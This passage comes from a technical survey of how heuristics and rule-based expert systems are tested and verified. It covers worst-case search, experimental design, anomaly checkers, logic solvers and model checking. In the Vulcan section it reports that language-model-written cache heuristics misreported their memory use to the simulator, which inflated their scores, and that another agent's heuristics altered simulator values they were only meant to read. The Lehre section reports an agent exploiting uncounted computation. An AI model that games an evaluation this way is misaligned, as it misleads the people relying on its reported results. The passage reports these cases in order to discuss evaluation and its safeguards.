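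When items have both a weight and a volume, a common version of the heuristic sorts them by the sum of the two. An earlier example had shown this version approaching twice the optimum, but only as loads grew without limit. MetaOpt found loads of every size tried for which the heuristic reached twice the optimum, including 12 items that fit in four containers but that the heuristic spread over eight. The researchers then used the pattern in these loads to prove that such loads exist for every optimum above one container.

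MetaOpt can handle a heuristic only if someone can express it as a set of constraints or as a convex optimisation problem, where any solution that small changes cannot improve is also the best overall. Ready-made functions help express if-statements, greedy choices and random choices. The cargo planner's packing routine could be expressed this way, but a heuristic that exists only as thousands of lines of code would first need a mathematical model. MetaOpt would then miss any bug that is in the code but not in the model, like the overflow in binary search.

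Simpler searches work on any program that can run, but they are often weaker. In the traffic tests, MetaOpt found gaps 1.7 to 17 times larger than the best of random search, hill climbing and simulated annealing. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) instead uses FunSearch, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score best. Here the programs generate bad inputs, and they are short and readable enough for experts to improve. For a clustering problem that had no useful lower bound, FunSearch found an input with a ratio of 1.538, and the experts modified it to prove a bound of about 1.618.

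### Hooker's case against races

A heuristic's worst case doesn't show which part of it makes it good or bad on other inputs. Researchers usually compare a new heuristic with its competitors on a common set of problems and publish if it wins. In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) objected that these comparisons show which program is faster but not why. The programs differ in many ways, and the winner may win because of a better idea, a more skilled programmer or decades of refinement. Some companies also keep their programs' methods secret.

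Hooker proposed controlled experiments instead, comparing two programs that differ in only one respect. He used SAT solvers as his example. Many of them choose a variable, try it as true and then as false, and simplify the formula each time. The heuristic for choosing the variable is called a branching rule, and some rules work much better than others.

Hooker and Vinay tested two explanations of why some rules work well. One was that good rules make the remaining formula as likely as possible to have a solution, and the other was that they simplify it as much as possible. They modelled both mathematically, derived predictions about which rules would do best, and tried the rules in otherwise plain solvers. The first explanation's predictions failed, while the second's agreed with the results. None of the solvers was as fast as the best published ones, so the study would have counted as a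 failure if judged by speed alone.

Hooker also recommended measuring whatever the explanation predicts, which is often not running time. Both explanations were about how many branches the solver explores. The number of branches is the same on any computer and does not depend on the programmer's skill at writing fast code.

The same approach could show whether the cargo planner should sort pallets by weight. An engineer would make two versions that differ only in the sorting, then choose factors that might matter, such as the number of pallets (20 or 60), the share of heavy ones (low or high) and the number of forbidden pairs (none or many). Each version would pack 400 generated cargoes, 50 for each of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Testing every combination is called a factorial design.

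Suppose sorting saves two pallets per flight when heavy pallets are common and none when they are rare. In a race on an equal mixture of the two kinds of cargo, the average saving would be one pallet, which is wrong for both. The factorial design would show this difference, which is a reason to sort only when heavy pallets are common.

The generated cargoes are deliberately artificial, so their overall average does not estimate performance in service. To estimate that, the airline needs a representative sample of its own flights. Hooker accepted standard test problems for judging finished products, but not for studying how heuristics work.

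### Biased test problems

Collections of standard test problems tend to favour existing methods. Hooker explains that researchers usually introduce these problems in papers about new algorithms, which they would not have published unless the algorithms solved most of the problems. Later algorithms must do well on the same problems to be published, so a method with different strengths looks like a failure.

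Randomly generated problems have a different bias, because they almost never contain some of the structures found in practical problems. Researchers found that random SAT formulas are hardest when the ratio of clauses to variables is near a critical value. Practical formulas with the same ratio vary greatly in difficulty because of these structures.

How good a heuristic appears can depend heavily on the problems used to test it. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared bin-packing heuristics written by language models with ones designed by people, on a large collection of problems. The language models' heuristics clearly won on the class of problems used to develop them, but most did not do well on other classes. Two ranked eighth and tenth on average across the collection. One generalised and came second on the independent problems.

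### Tuning and reporting

Most heuristics have adjustable settings, and choosing them on the test problems inflates the results. Suppose an engineer tries 20 equally good settings whose scores differ only by independent, normally distributed errors. The best-scoring one will, on average, look about 1.9 standard deviations better than it is. The usual remedy is to tune on one set of problems and report the results on a separate set. Comparing a carefully tuned new heuristic with others left on their default settings is also unfair.

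In *Designing and Reporting on Computational Experiments with Heuristic Methods*, Barr, Golden and colleagues (1995) recommend using the same heuristic settings for all problems or giving a rule that derives them from each problem. Researchers should also report how much small changes in the settings affect the results. If a heuristic has no natural stopping point, they should explain how they chose one. Barr and colleagues call it unethical to make long runs and then devise a stopping rule that makes the heuristic look good.

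An average can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose one version of the planner leaves one pallet behind on each of 100 flights, while another leaves none behind on 95 flights and 20 on each of the other five. Both average one pallet per flight, but the airline would notice the difference. A useful report would therefore give the spread of the results and the worst one, along with the average. If the heuristic makes random choices, testers should run it several times on each problem and report all the runs. Barr and colleagues also ask authors to report the types of problem on which their heuristic fails.

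Readers also need something to compare the score with, ideally the optimum. If nobody knows the optimum, a bound can take its place, but Barr and colleagues warn that a gap of 20 to 30% between the bound and the heuristic's answer is probably too wide to be informative. A gap that wide could come from a poor heuristic or a loose bound. The heuristic can also be compared with a simple method. For a heuristic that improves a plan step by step, this could be a program that makes the same kind of improvements from random starting plans and keeps the best result.

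### Vulcan: fifty heuristics that misreported their memory

Language models can now write and test heuristics faster than people can read them, so the quality of the automatic test matters more. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027; first released in December 2025) gives an example from caches, which keep copies of data in fast memory. When a cache is full, an eviction heuristic chooses what to discard. The researchers ran 17 existing heuristics on 106 recordings of storage traffic, and none was the best on even half of them. This is a good reason to want a specialised heuristic for each workload.

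In a preliminary experiment, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote fifty eviction heuristics, building on the most successful ones as it went. A simulator ran each heuristic on ten recordings and measured how often the cache held the requested data. Each heuristic also had to report how many bytes of metadata it kept per stored object, because metadata takes up memory too. The simulator relied on this figure to decide whether another object would fit.

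All the heuristics had passed the automatic evaluation, but when the researchers read the code, they found that the reports were false. Some heuristics reported 16 bytes per object but used up to 40. The study's appendix describes the problem as recurring across all fifty heuristics, while its main text mentions only "several", including the best one.

Suppose a cache holds 1,000,000 bytes and each object takes 100 bytes plus 40 bytes of notes, so 7,142 objects fit. If the heuristic reports only 16 bytes of notes per object, the simulator admits 8,620 objects, which need about 1,207,000 bytes. The cache is then 21% over its limit, so it finds more of the requested data and the heuristic scores higher. The advantage would be smaller with larger objects, but a search that keeps the highest-scoring heuristics will favour even a small one.

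A more capable coding agent did not make this mistake but made others. Four of its ten heuristics changed values in the simulator that they were only supposed to read. The second-best heuristic had a bug that released the same memory twice, which can crash a program. The tests never triggered this bug because they used only one of the simulator's two ways of removing an object.

In Vulcan, the system that Dwivedula and colleagues built in response, the language model writes only a short function, such as one that scores each object's value to the cache. Code written and maintained by people stores the notes, tracks memory use and carries out the decision. The model must also write in a restricted language without pointers, recursion or unlimited loops. Every valid program in this language is guaranteed to finish and cannot corrupt or leak memory.

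These guarantees do not show that the heuristic is any good, since a function that always discarded the most useful object would satisfy all of them. Performance still has to be measured, and the most prominent results, such as up to half as many cache misses, are for the most favourable cases. The restrictions can also be too tight. In another experiment, the model could only choose among eight objects that an older heuristic had already selected, and it performed barely better than that heuristic.

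### Robusta: designing a heuristic around its failures

Systems such as FunSearch usually score a heuristic on random or typical inputs, which may include none of the bad ones. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, combined this kind of search with MetaOpt in a system called Robusta. They started with demand pinning, and the system worked as follows:

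1. MetaOpt and a related tool found groups of inputs on which demand pinning did badly, and identified where its routes differed from the best ones.
2. A language model turned these differences into suggestions for improvement.
3. The model wrote new heuristics for each group, and the search favoured those with the smallest worst-case gap.

In one group, a few large demands competed with many small ones for the same links. The new heuristic for this group places the large demands first, the reverse of demand pinning. Operators can choose a heuristic by inspecting the traffic, or run several and keep the best answer.

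Karimi and colleagues tested the result on a 20-node network, using 1,500 inputs that the language model had not seen. Its worst gap was 0.5% of demand pinning's worst gap, compared with 14% for heuristics from FunSearch alone, hence their claim of a 28-fold improvement. They repeated each experiment 20 times, which is good practice for a method that depends on chance.

But 0.5% is the worst result on 1,500 inputs, not a proved limit. MetaOpt had searched for the weaknesses of demand pinning, and the new heuristics may have different ones. Repeating the search would have required a mathematical model of each new heuristic, which the language models could not provide. The results were more modest on a network of 196 nodes, where a heuristic developed on a smaller network reduced the worst gap from 46% to 27%.

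### Proved running times for new heuristics

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Lehre judged AI agents' heuristics only by the running-time bounds the agents proved for them, and did not compare the heuristics by running them.

The proofs use a measure of how far the heuristic is from its goal. If this distance starts at 1 and falls by at least 0.01 per step on average, the heuristic needs at most 100 steps on average to reach 0. The agent has to invent a suitable measure and prove that each step makes enough progress. In Lehre's version, the agent shows that a step reduces the distance by at least *ε* with probability at least *p*, and that steps in the wrong direction are rare enough. The expected number of steps is then at most 4/(*εp*).

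Such a limit can be correct but far too high. In one test problem, the heuristic must find a hidden string of *n* bits. After each guess, it learns how many bits are right before the first wrong one, counting in a hidden order. For *n* = 100, the results were:

| Source of the figure | Expected number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Agent's first proof | at most 4,203,216 |
| Agent's proof after Lehre supplied a helpful inequality | at most about 112,000 |
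| Known formula for this heuristic, ignoring smaller terms | about 6,800 |

Both proofs concern essentially the same heuristic, so the improvement came from better mathematics. Anyone who ranked heuristics by their proved limits could easily choose the wrong one. But even a loose limit on the average running time is useful. Running time cannot be negative, so the chance of needing more than ten times the limit is at most 10%.

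The limits also count only guesses, not the computation between them. In two of the 12 completed runs, the agent exploited this on a problem with no known fast general method. Its heuristic used a modest number of guesses to learn the whole problem, then computed the best answer without guessing again. The proof was valid, but that computation could take longer than any user would wait. In another run, the proved limit was only slightly better than the limit for random guessing. The other nine runs produced limits that grow reasonably slowly with the size of the problem and do not depend on uncounted computation. Even for these, an engineer would have to run the heuristic to learn how many seconds it takes.

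## Checking a rule base without running it

Engineers can judge a packing routine by the plans it produces, but they often have no external standard for judging a rule base. They can still check its rules against one another. If one rule sends battery pallets to the aft hold and another sends them to the forward hold, the rule base needs correcting, and a program can detect the conflict without any knowledge of batteries or aircraft.

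Programs of this kind search for anomalies, which Paschke, in *Verification, Validation and Integrity of Distributed and Interchanged Rule Based Policies*, defines as symptoms of possible errors. Errors themselves directly affect what a rule base does. Rushby explains that a tool can find an anomaly only where a programmer has expressed the same intention twice. If a programmer declares a variable as a whole number and then stores text in it, either the declaration or the stored value must be a mistake. Rule languages require few such declarations, so a tool has little basis for rejecting a grammatically correct set of rules.

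### Six kinds of anomaly

| Anomaly | One rule | Another rule | What is suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | If a pallet is tall and heavy, strap it twice | If a pallet is heavy and tall, strap it twice | The rules are the same |
| Subsumption | If a pallet contains solvent, record it as flammable | If a pallet contains solvent and is sealed, record it as flammable | The second rule applies only where the first already does |
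| Conflict | If a pallet contains batteries, put it in the aft hold | If a pallet contains batteries, put it in the forward hold | A pallet can't be in both holds |
| Circularity | If a pallet is urgent, unload it first | If a pallet unloads first, treat it as urgent | Each rule depends on the other |
| Unreachable rule | If a pallet contains solvent, record it as "flamable" | If a pallet is flammable, put it in the aft hold | Because of the misspelling, nothing triggers the second rule |
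| Missing case | If a pallet is small, use one strap | If a pallet is large, use four straps | No rule covers medium pallets |

Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, define all six logically and warn that the cause may differ from the symptom. Whoever wrote the subsumed rule about sealed solvent may have meant to treat sealed pallets differently. If so, the rule's conclusion is wrong, and deleting the rule as superfluous would remove the only trace of what was intended.

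The harm an anomaly does depends on the inference engine. Circular rules won't run forever in an engine like CLIPS, which fires a rule only once on the same facts. A duplicate rule does harm immediately in a program that adds up evidence, as MYCIN did, because the same evidence counts twice. In other programs, it is harmless until someone updates one copy and forgets the other.

### ONCOCIN's table and CHECK

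Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, describe a checker for ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors treating cancer patients under experimental protocols. The team used the checker while they were still writing the rules, before there was a working system to test. It worked as follows:

1. Collect all the rules that set the same item, such as the dose of one drug within one combination of drugs.
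2. List every fact that appears in the conditions of those rules.
3. Make a table with a row for every combination of values, and enter the rules that apply to each.
4. Report every row in which two rules give the same result, two rules give different results, or no rule applies.

For one drug, the dose depended on three facts: whether the patient's blood counts allowed a normal dose, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. The table therefore had 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows, one for each combination. The checker found a redundant pair of rules, a conflicting pair and two rows without a rule. One of the rows without a rule was for a patient in the first cycle, with no recent radiation, whose blood counts required a lower dose. The checker drafted a rule for this row in English and left the dose blank for the oncologist to fill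 in.

Some combinations, such as Suwa and colleagues' example of pregnant men, never occur and so need no rule. An expert therefore had to review the checker's reports, but even false alarms could be useful. When the checker proposed a rule for a meaningless combination, the team realised that they had stored several alternatives as separate yes-or-no facts and that a single fact with several values would be more logical. Suwa and colleagues considered conflict certain to be an error, but not redundancy or subsumption.

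An older Stanford program, TEIRESIAS, looked for missing conditions by comparing a new rule with the existing ones. In Rushby's example, it points out that all the rules mentioning two particular facts also mention the patient's age, and prompts the doctor to consider adding a clause about age. Such comments are only hints, but the program doesn't need a table to produce them.

*Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) extended the list of anomalies and described CHECK, a program written to find them in Lockheed's expert systems. CHECK compares every pair of rules, first their conditions, then their conclusions, and then the conclusions of each with the conditions of the other. Two rules with the same conditions and opposite conclusions conflict. The last comparison shows which rules can trigger which, and so reveals circular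 chains. A rule base with *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 500 rules have 124,750 pairs, which a computer can easily check.

### A conflict that no pair of rules reveals

Rushby gives a set of rules that passes such comparisons and still contradicts itself. In cargo terms, the essential four are:

1. If a pallet contains solvent or an alcohol-based vaccine, it is flammable. (*P* or *Q* gives *A*.)
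2. If a pallet contains an alcohol-based vaccine or fresh fish, it needs cooling. (*Q* or *R* gives *B*.)
3. If a pallet is flammable, it goes in the aft hold. (*A* gives *D*.)
4. If a pallet needs cooling, it does not go in the aft hold. (*B* gives not-*D*.)

A pallet of the vaccine is flammable by rule 1 and needs cooling by rule 2, so rule 3 sends it to the aft hold and rule 4 keeps it out. CHECK does not report this conflict because it reports one only when two rules have identical conditions, and "flammable" and "needs cooling" are different conditions.

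A checker could instead report every pair of rules that have incompatible conclusions and might both apply. A table like ONCOCIN's would have a row for pallets that are both flammable and in need of cooling, where rules 3 and 4 conflict. But the table for the hold doesn't include rules 1 and 2, so it can't show whether such a pallet exists. If no product were both flammable and perishable, and each pallet held only one product, the warning would be false.

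Pairwise checks also miss some redundancy. Suppose one rule classes pallets of solvent as flammable, a second sends flammable pallets aft, and a third sends pallets of solvent aft. The third rule is redundant because the first two together imply it, but it doesn't duplicate either one.

### Asking a logic solver

Kirstie Bellman and Donald Walter proposed a better procedure in the 1980s. They described it in the language of algebra, and Rushby restated it as a series of questions for a logic solver:

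1. For each possible conclusion, collect the conditions of all the rules that lead to it and join them with "or". This gives the combined condition for that conclusion.
2. For each pair of incompatible conclusions, ask whether both combined conditions can be true together. If they can, the solver returns a case in which the rules conflict.
3. For each item that should always receive a value, join the combined conditions for all its possible values with "or" and ask whether the result is always true. If it isn't, the solver returns a case that no rule covers.

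When rules form a chain, step 1 has to trace their conditions back to facts that a user enters. For the cargo rules, the combined condition is *P* or *Q* for "aft" and *Q* or *R* for "not aft". Both conditions are true if *Q* is true, so the solver can return the vaccine. Both are also true if *P* and *R* are true, which means the pallet holds both solvent and fish. If the airline never mixes products on a pallet, an engineer can add that as a constraint, and only the vaccine case remains. According to Preece and colleagues, experts often realize they need to state such a constraint only when a checker reports an absurd case.

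Rushby applies step 3 to an example from Bellman and Walter in which one item can be "high", "medium" or "false". It depends on a yes-or-no condition and a whole number:

| Condition | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True | 35 or more | high |
| True | more than 10 and less than 35 | high |
| True | 10 or less | false |
| False | more than 20 | high |
| False | more than 6 and at most 20 | medium |
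| False | less than 6 | false |

When the condition is false and the number is exactly 6, no row applies. Bellman and Walter needed several pages of algebra to show that the rules were incomplete. Rushby typed the formula into a theorem prover, which failed to prove that the rows cover everything. When he changed "less than 6" to "at most 6", the proof succeeded within a couple of seconds. (The boundary at 35 also deserves a question, because the result is "high" on both sides of it.)

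Logic can also show that rules keep a minimum requirement, which none of the six anomalies is about. Rushby took three rules from a textbook program that packs groceries into bags. A bag counts as full when it holds 6 large, 12 medium or 24 small items, or an equivalent mixture. Large items weigh up to 4 pounds and the others up to 2, and a bag may break at 30 pounds. The proof starts from an empty bag, which is safe, and asks whether each rule can turn a safe bag into an unsafe one:

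- The rule for large items adds them only to a bag of large items, so the bag never weighs more than 6 × 4 = 24 pounds.
- The rule for medium items likewise never exceeds 12 × 2 = 24 pounds.
- The rule for small items adds them to any bag that isn't full. A bag with 14 small items can weigh 28 pounds, and one more makes 30.

The third rule is therefore unsafe. Rushby calculated that testing every order of up to 100 items would take about 8 × 10⁷⁷ runs.

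### The cost of following chains

ONCOCIN's tables stayed small because each covered one item in one context. A table for *p* facts, each with *m* possible values, has *mᵖ* rows. Preece and colleagues checked a real rule base with 144 rules and 49 inputs, each with three possible values. A complete table for it would need 3⁴⁹ rows, about 2.4 × 10²³.

Tracing conclusions back to the inputs avoids the table, but the number of routes can grow quickly. If three rules lead to each conclusion and each rule depends on one earlier conclusion, a chain of five steps has 3⁵ = 243 routes and a chain of ten has 59,049.

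Ginsberg's program KB-Reducer, described in *Knowledge-Base Reduction* (1988), worked out every minimal set of inputs that leads to each conclusion. Although it did not check for missing cases, it could in principle find every contradiction and redundancy in rules without variables. Any method with that guarantee is slow in the worst case, but Ginsberg found his feasible for fairly complex real rule bases. Preece and colleagues report that KB-Reducer took ten hours to check a rule base of 570 rules, for which it generated 35,000 sets of inputs.

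COVER, the tool that Preece and colleagues built, also looks for missing cases. To limit the number of combinations, it combines only inputs that existing rules connect, and it tries small combinations first. If a small combination leads to no conclusion, COVER skips all the larger ones that contain it. For the rule base with 49 inputs, it generated about 11,000 combinations.

This economy has a price, which shows in an example that Preece and colleagues use to explain the method. Three rules classify members of a university:

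- Someone who is enrolled and has no degree is an undergraduate.
- Someone who is not enrolled and has a degree is on the staff.
- Someone who has a degree and teaches is a professor.

| Enrolled | Has a degree | Teaches | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Either | Undergraduate |
| No | Yes | No | Staff |
| No | Yes | Yes | Staff and professor |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Professor |
| Yes | Yes | No | None |
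| No | No | Either | None |

COVER reports the gaps "not enrolled, no degree" and "does not teach". The first is exact, but the second is too broad, because the rules classify many people who don't teach. The actual gap is people who are enrolled, have a degree and don't teach, such as typical graduate students. COVER never generates that combination because no rule connects enrolment with teaching. Preece and colleagues acknowledge that their minimal reports may leave out relevant facts, but prefer them to a long list of specific cases.

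A current SAT solver can search for the exact inputs that no rule covers without listing every combination. The engineer gives it one formula stating that none of the rules applies. Whenever the solver reaches a dead end, it identifies the few values that caused it and avoids that combination from then on, which can rule out an enormous number of cases at once. SMT solvers combine this search with arithmetic, so they can handle conditions such as "less than 6". Some formulas still take exponentially long, but one with 49 three-valued inputs is small compared with the circuit problems that these solvers routinely handle.

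Simple rules can be checked without this search. Glover and Greenberg (1988), in *Logical Testing for Rule-Base Management*, treat facts as points and simple implications as arrows, which lets them find inconsistency and circular reasoning in time proportional to the size of the diagram. Preece and colleagues recommend running quick checks after every few changes and the full search only after major ones. Fixing the simple anomalies first also shortens later reports, because one conflicting pair at the end of several chains produces a warning for each combination of chains.

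### Why logic and rule engines disagree

An engineer who asks a solver whether a set of rules is consistent can get a reassuring answer to the wrong question. Rushby takes an example from Ginsberg with two rules, "*p* gives *q*" and "*p* and *r* gives not-*q*". They could be:

- If a pallet contains batteries, it may fly.
- If a pallet contains batteries and is damaged, it may not fly.

In logic, a set of statements is consistent if all of them can be true together. These two rules are both true as long as no pallet contains damaged batteries, so the solver reports "consistent". But a rule engine doesn't rule out such pallets. When a clerk enters one, both rules fire, and the program records both that the pallet may fly and that it may not.

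The engineer should instead ask whether any permitted input leads to incompatible conclusions, as in step 2 of the procedure above. The combined condition for "may fly" is *p*, and the one for "may not fly" is *p* and *r*. A damaged battery pallet satisfies both.

Negation causes a similar disagreement. Many engines treat anything they can't derive as false, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. In ordinary logic, "the pallet is not flammable" needs evidence, but such an engine treats it as true if nobody has recorded the pallet as flammable yet. This is why the exception "unless the pallet is recorded as flammable" failed for pallet 7.

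Rushby complained that the early checkers had no formal definitions of consistency and completeness, and that the rule languages had no clear meaning. Preece and colleagues supplied definitions four years later, but only for engines that never withdraw a conclusion. The cargo planner's engine does withdraw facts, deleting "has no hold yet" when it assigns a hold. An engineer should therefore find out what kind of engine a checker assumes before relying on it.

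### Deliberate exceptions and decision tables

The rule about damaged batteries may be an intentional exception to the general rule. In ONCOCIN, each rule had a label (initial, normal or default) that recorded such intentions, and the engine tried the three groups in that order. In the table for the drug dose, a default rule and a normal rule gave different doses for the same patient. The checker didn't report a conflict, because the engine would use the default only if every normal rule failed.

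Other rule writers rely on the order of the rules in the file, putting the specific rule before the general one. Preece and colleagues think a checker should warn about this even when it is deliberate, because another engine may try the rules in a different order. A safer way is to write the exception into the general rule, as in "if a pallet contains batteries and is not damaged, it may fly." Order then no longer matters, and the solver finds no conflict. However, somebody must edit the general rule for every new exception. In an engine with the closed-world assumption, the rule also lets a damaged pallet fly if the clerk forgot to enter the damage.

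Decision tables state how to treat overlaps. Business analysts use them to write rules as rows, with columns for the conditions and the result, and Decision Model and Notation, a common standard for such tables, gives each one a "hit policy". Suppose a table sets the number of straps by weight:

| Row | Weight of the pallet | Straps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 1,000 kg | 1 |
| 2 | From 1,000 kg to 3,000 kg | 2 |
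| 3 | 3,000 kg or more | 4 |

A pallet of exactly 3,000 kg matches both row 2 and row 3, and four of the six pallets in the planner's original load have that weight. Under the "unique" policy, any overlap is an error. Under "any", rows may overlap only if they give the same result, and these rows don't, so the overlap is still an error. Under "first", the top matching row applies and the pallet gets two straps, which is legal but may not be what the author wanted. A checker for a "first" table should look for rows that earlier rows cover completely, because those rows can never take effect.

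Such a table is fairly easy to check because each row covers a range of values for each condition, and a program can compare the ranges directly. If one table's result feeds into another, the rules form chains again, and checking them requires a solver.

### Model checking the rules

A logic solver works out which conclusions follow from an input, but it does not show what happens when rules fire in different orders. A model checker follows the engine step by step and explores every order. Pallet 7 needs cooling, contains solvent and has no hold. Rule 1 records solvent as flammable, rule 2 sends flammable pallets without a hold aft, and rule 3 sends pallets that need cooling and have no hold forward. There are three possible runs:

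- Rule 1, then rule 2: the flammable pallet is in the aft hold.
- Rule 1, then rule 3: the flammable pallet is in the forward hold.
- Rule 3, then rule 1: the flammable pallet is in the forward hold.

The program can be in only five states, including the start. If the engineer requires that no flammable pallet ends up in the forward hold, the model checker reports a run that breaks the requirement. Once rules 1 and 2 have priority over rule 3, only the first run is possible and the check succeeds.

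*Verification of Confliction and Unreachability in Rule-Based Expert Systems with Model Checking* (Pira, Zand Miralvand and Soltani, 2014) applies a general-purpose model checker to five rules and finds two that conflict and one that never fires. The rule that never fires requires a certain fact to be false, but the model starts with only one other fact known. The rule is therefore unreachable only from that starting point, and deleting it would be a mistake if users can enter the missing fact.

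Pira and colleagues also claim that the number of states grows only with the square of the number of rules. Their count takes into account which rule the program is applying, but not the values of the facts. Thirty facts that can each be true, false or unknown have 3³⁰ possible combinations of values, or about 200 trillion.

*Automated Verification of Interactive Rule-Based Configuration Systems (Additional Material)* (Dhungana, Tang and colleagues, 2013) deals with a harder case, a system that Siemens used to configure products such as steel plants. Users answer questions, and after each answer the rules fill in or change other values. One fault in the paper's example is that the type of casting machine depends on which of two questions the user answers first. Another is that three values keep changing one another forever.

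Their prototype searched the states of this example in 0.037 seconds. It created 99 states, found the endless cycle and flagged 12 states as inconsistent, but it did not yet check whether the order of the answers matters. On randomly generated rule bases, the time rose steeply:

| Size of the rule base | Result for 20 rule bases |
|---|---|
| 20 variables, 30 rules | All finished within 1.5 seconds |
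| 60 variables, 90 rules | All finished, the slowest in nearly 8 minutes |
| 100 variables, 150 rules | 16 finished, 4 were still running when the system stopped them after about 12 minutes |

Every rule base with 60 or more variables whose check finished was inconsistent. Finding one contradiction is usually quicker than ruling out all of them, so the times probably understate how long it takes to confirm that a rule base of that size is consistent.

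Researchers still look for the same anomalies in new kinds of rules. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) checks fuzzy rules for ethical decisions, with a medical case as the example. In a fuzzy rule, a condition such as "the risk is high" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The method converts the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from facts through rules to new facts, and searches the states the net can reach for gaps, contradictions, cycles and redundancy. Contradictions are harder to define in fuzzy rules because "the risk is medium" and "the risk is high" can both be partly true, and two opposing rules may then both have some effect.

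Paschke objected that model checking takes too much computation, cannot handle expressive rule languages and requires expertise in both the rules and the checking tool. He preferred test cases written in the rule language itself, which the people who maintain the rules can understand.

### Diagnosis models and medical ontologies

Less expertise is needed when a program can translate the knowledge automatically. NASA's Livingstone, the diagnostic part of Remote Agent, uses a model of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails. Menzies and Pecheur describe a translator that converts such a model into the language of the SMV model checker and the results back again. Engineers at Kennedy Space Center used it on a model of a plant for making rocket propellant from the atmosphere of Mars. The model had 10⁵⁰ states, but SMV could process it in less than a minute because SMV represents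 large groups of states by formulas and because every state was at most three steps from the start.

Remote Agent's conventional code took more work to check. In 1997, a NASA team used another model checker on parts of the executive and found five errors in how its threads interacted. One was the same kind of error as the deadlock that froze the system in space two years later. The checking took less than a week, but building the model from the code by hand took about a month and a half. This supports the old argument that declarative knowledge is easier to verify, at least for a diagnosis model that an engineer has kept free of procedural code.

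A model checker can also show whether a diagnosis is possible. It runs two copies of the model side by side and looks for a pair of histories with identical observations but different faults. If such a pair exists, no diagnostic program can tell the faults apart. The loader's rule about overweight pallets has this problem unless its observations also include the total weight.

Medical ontologies store definitions of terms and relations between them instead of if-then rules. One of the largest is SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for health records. A program called a reasoner works out which terms are special cases of others and reports any definition that nothing could satisfy. For example, if the ontology states that nothing is both a virus and a bacterium, the reasoner will report the definition of an infection whose only cause is both. Reasoners of this kind treat an unstated fact as unknown, not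 false, so they don't report details missing from a definition. Engineers have to check for these gaps separately.

A reasoner can also draw a false conclusion from a consistent ontology. Suppose an ontology defines every operation on a part of the body as an operation on the whole. This is reasonable for an examination, but the reasoner will also classify the amputation of a finger as an amputation of the hand. Because the ontology contains no contradiction, only someone who reads the derived list of hand amputations will notice the error.

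### Rules that pass every check and are still false

A checker treats "forward" and "aft" only as labels. If someone swapped the two words throughout the planner's rules, the checker would report the same conflicts and missing cases and give no new warning, even though flammable pallets would now go to the wrong hold.

Repairing an anomaly can introduce an error that the checker accepts. In Bellman and Walter's example, one row covers values more than 6 and the next covers values less than 6, so neither covers 6 itself. Changing "less than 6" to "at most 6" closes the gap and gives the result "false" for 6. Changing "more than 6" to "at least 6" in the row above also closes it, but gives "medium". The solver accepts either repair, so someone who knows what the number measures has to choose.

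## Running a rule base on test cases, and why so much stays untested

A static check can't show that a rule is true, so someone has to run the rule base on cases and judge the answers. Testers have often run very few cases. The blinded evaluation of MYCIN used ten, and the formal test of R1, which configured Digital's VAX computers, used 50. Rushby thought such small tests served to show that a system can work well, rather than to find out how often it works badly. Some of the obstacles to testing more come from the way rules work, while others affect any program that has many inputs or does an expert's job.

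### What makes a rule base hard to test

The text of a conventional program shows the order in which its steps can run. A tester can trace a path through the if-statements, choose an input that follows it, and then do the same for the next path. A rule base has no written order, because the inference engine chooses the next rule during the run. Rushby concludes that the notion of a path has no meaning for rules, so a tester can't directly measure what share of the paths a set of tests has followed. This matters less than it might seem, because a conventional program with a loop can have infinitely many paths, and no tester can follow all of those either.

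Conflict resolution causes more trouble, because a new rule can change what happens to rules it has nothing to do with. Suppose the clerk now enters a temperature for each chilled pallet and the unit on its label. For pallet 7, the entries are, in order: no hold yet, needs cooling at 41 degrees, contains solvent, label in Fahrenheit. The three original rules still send the pallet to the aft hold. A developer then adds a fourth:

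- Rule 4: if a pallet's label is in Fahrenheit, convert its temperature to Celsius and change the label.

Under CLIPS's depth strategy, rule 4 fires first because it matched last. It replaces "needs cooling at 41 degrees" with "needs cooling at 5 degrees". Rule 3 matches this new fact, goes to the top of the agenda and sends the pallet forward before rule 1 has recorded it as flammable. Rule 4 doesn't mention holds or solvent, and a test of the conversion alone would pass. A conventional program can go wrong in a similar way when two routines share a variable, but the programmer at least decides where the new step goes.

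Rules also affect one another through the intermediate conclusions they share. Valerie Barr measured this sharing in a small prototype of AI/RHEUM, a program for diagnosing rheumatic diseases (*Applications of Rule-Base Coverage Measures to Expert System Evaluation*, 1997). Of the intermediate conclusions that could lead to rheumatoid arthritis, 57% could also lead to mixed connective tissue disease. A developer who changes the rules for one disease therefore has to retest the other.

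A third difficulty, which Rushby warned about, is that very similar inputs can produce very different outputs. A weighing scale that is accurate at 1,000 kg and 3,000 kg is probably accurate at 2,000 kg, but a rule base that gives the right number of straps at 1,000 kg and 3,000 kg might have a faulty rule that applies only between 1,900 and 2,100 kg. Any program with if-statements can have this problem, but a rule base consists almost entirely of them.

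A passed test gives some information about other inputs that make exactly the same rule conditions true and false. The Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems* (1995) calls such a group of inputs a Hoffman region. If an engineer has proved that the rules meet a specification throughout a region, one test there is enough, barring faults in the computer or its system software. Without the proof, one test can mislead. Suppose pallets above 5,000 kg need a special floor plate, but no rule covers this requirement. A 3,500 kg pallet and a 6,000 kg pallet are then in the same region and get the same answer, which is right only for the lighter one.

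Somebody also has to judge each output, and for medical advice or fault diagnosis that may take an expert. This depends on the task, whether or not the program uses rules. For a list of forbidden goods, a clerk can look up the answer in the regulation. Menzies and Pecheur describe how Feather and Smith avoided expert judgement for the planner in NASA's Remote Agent. Feather and Smith loaded each plan into a database and turned the planner's constraints into queries that automatically reported any violation.

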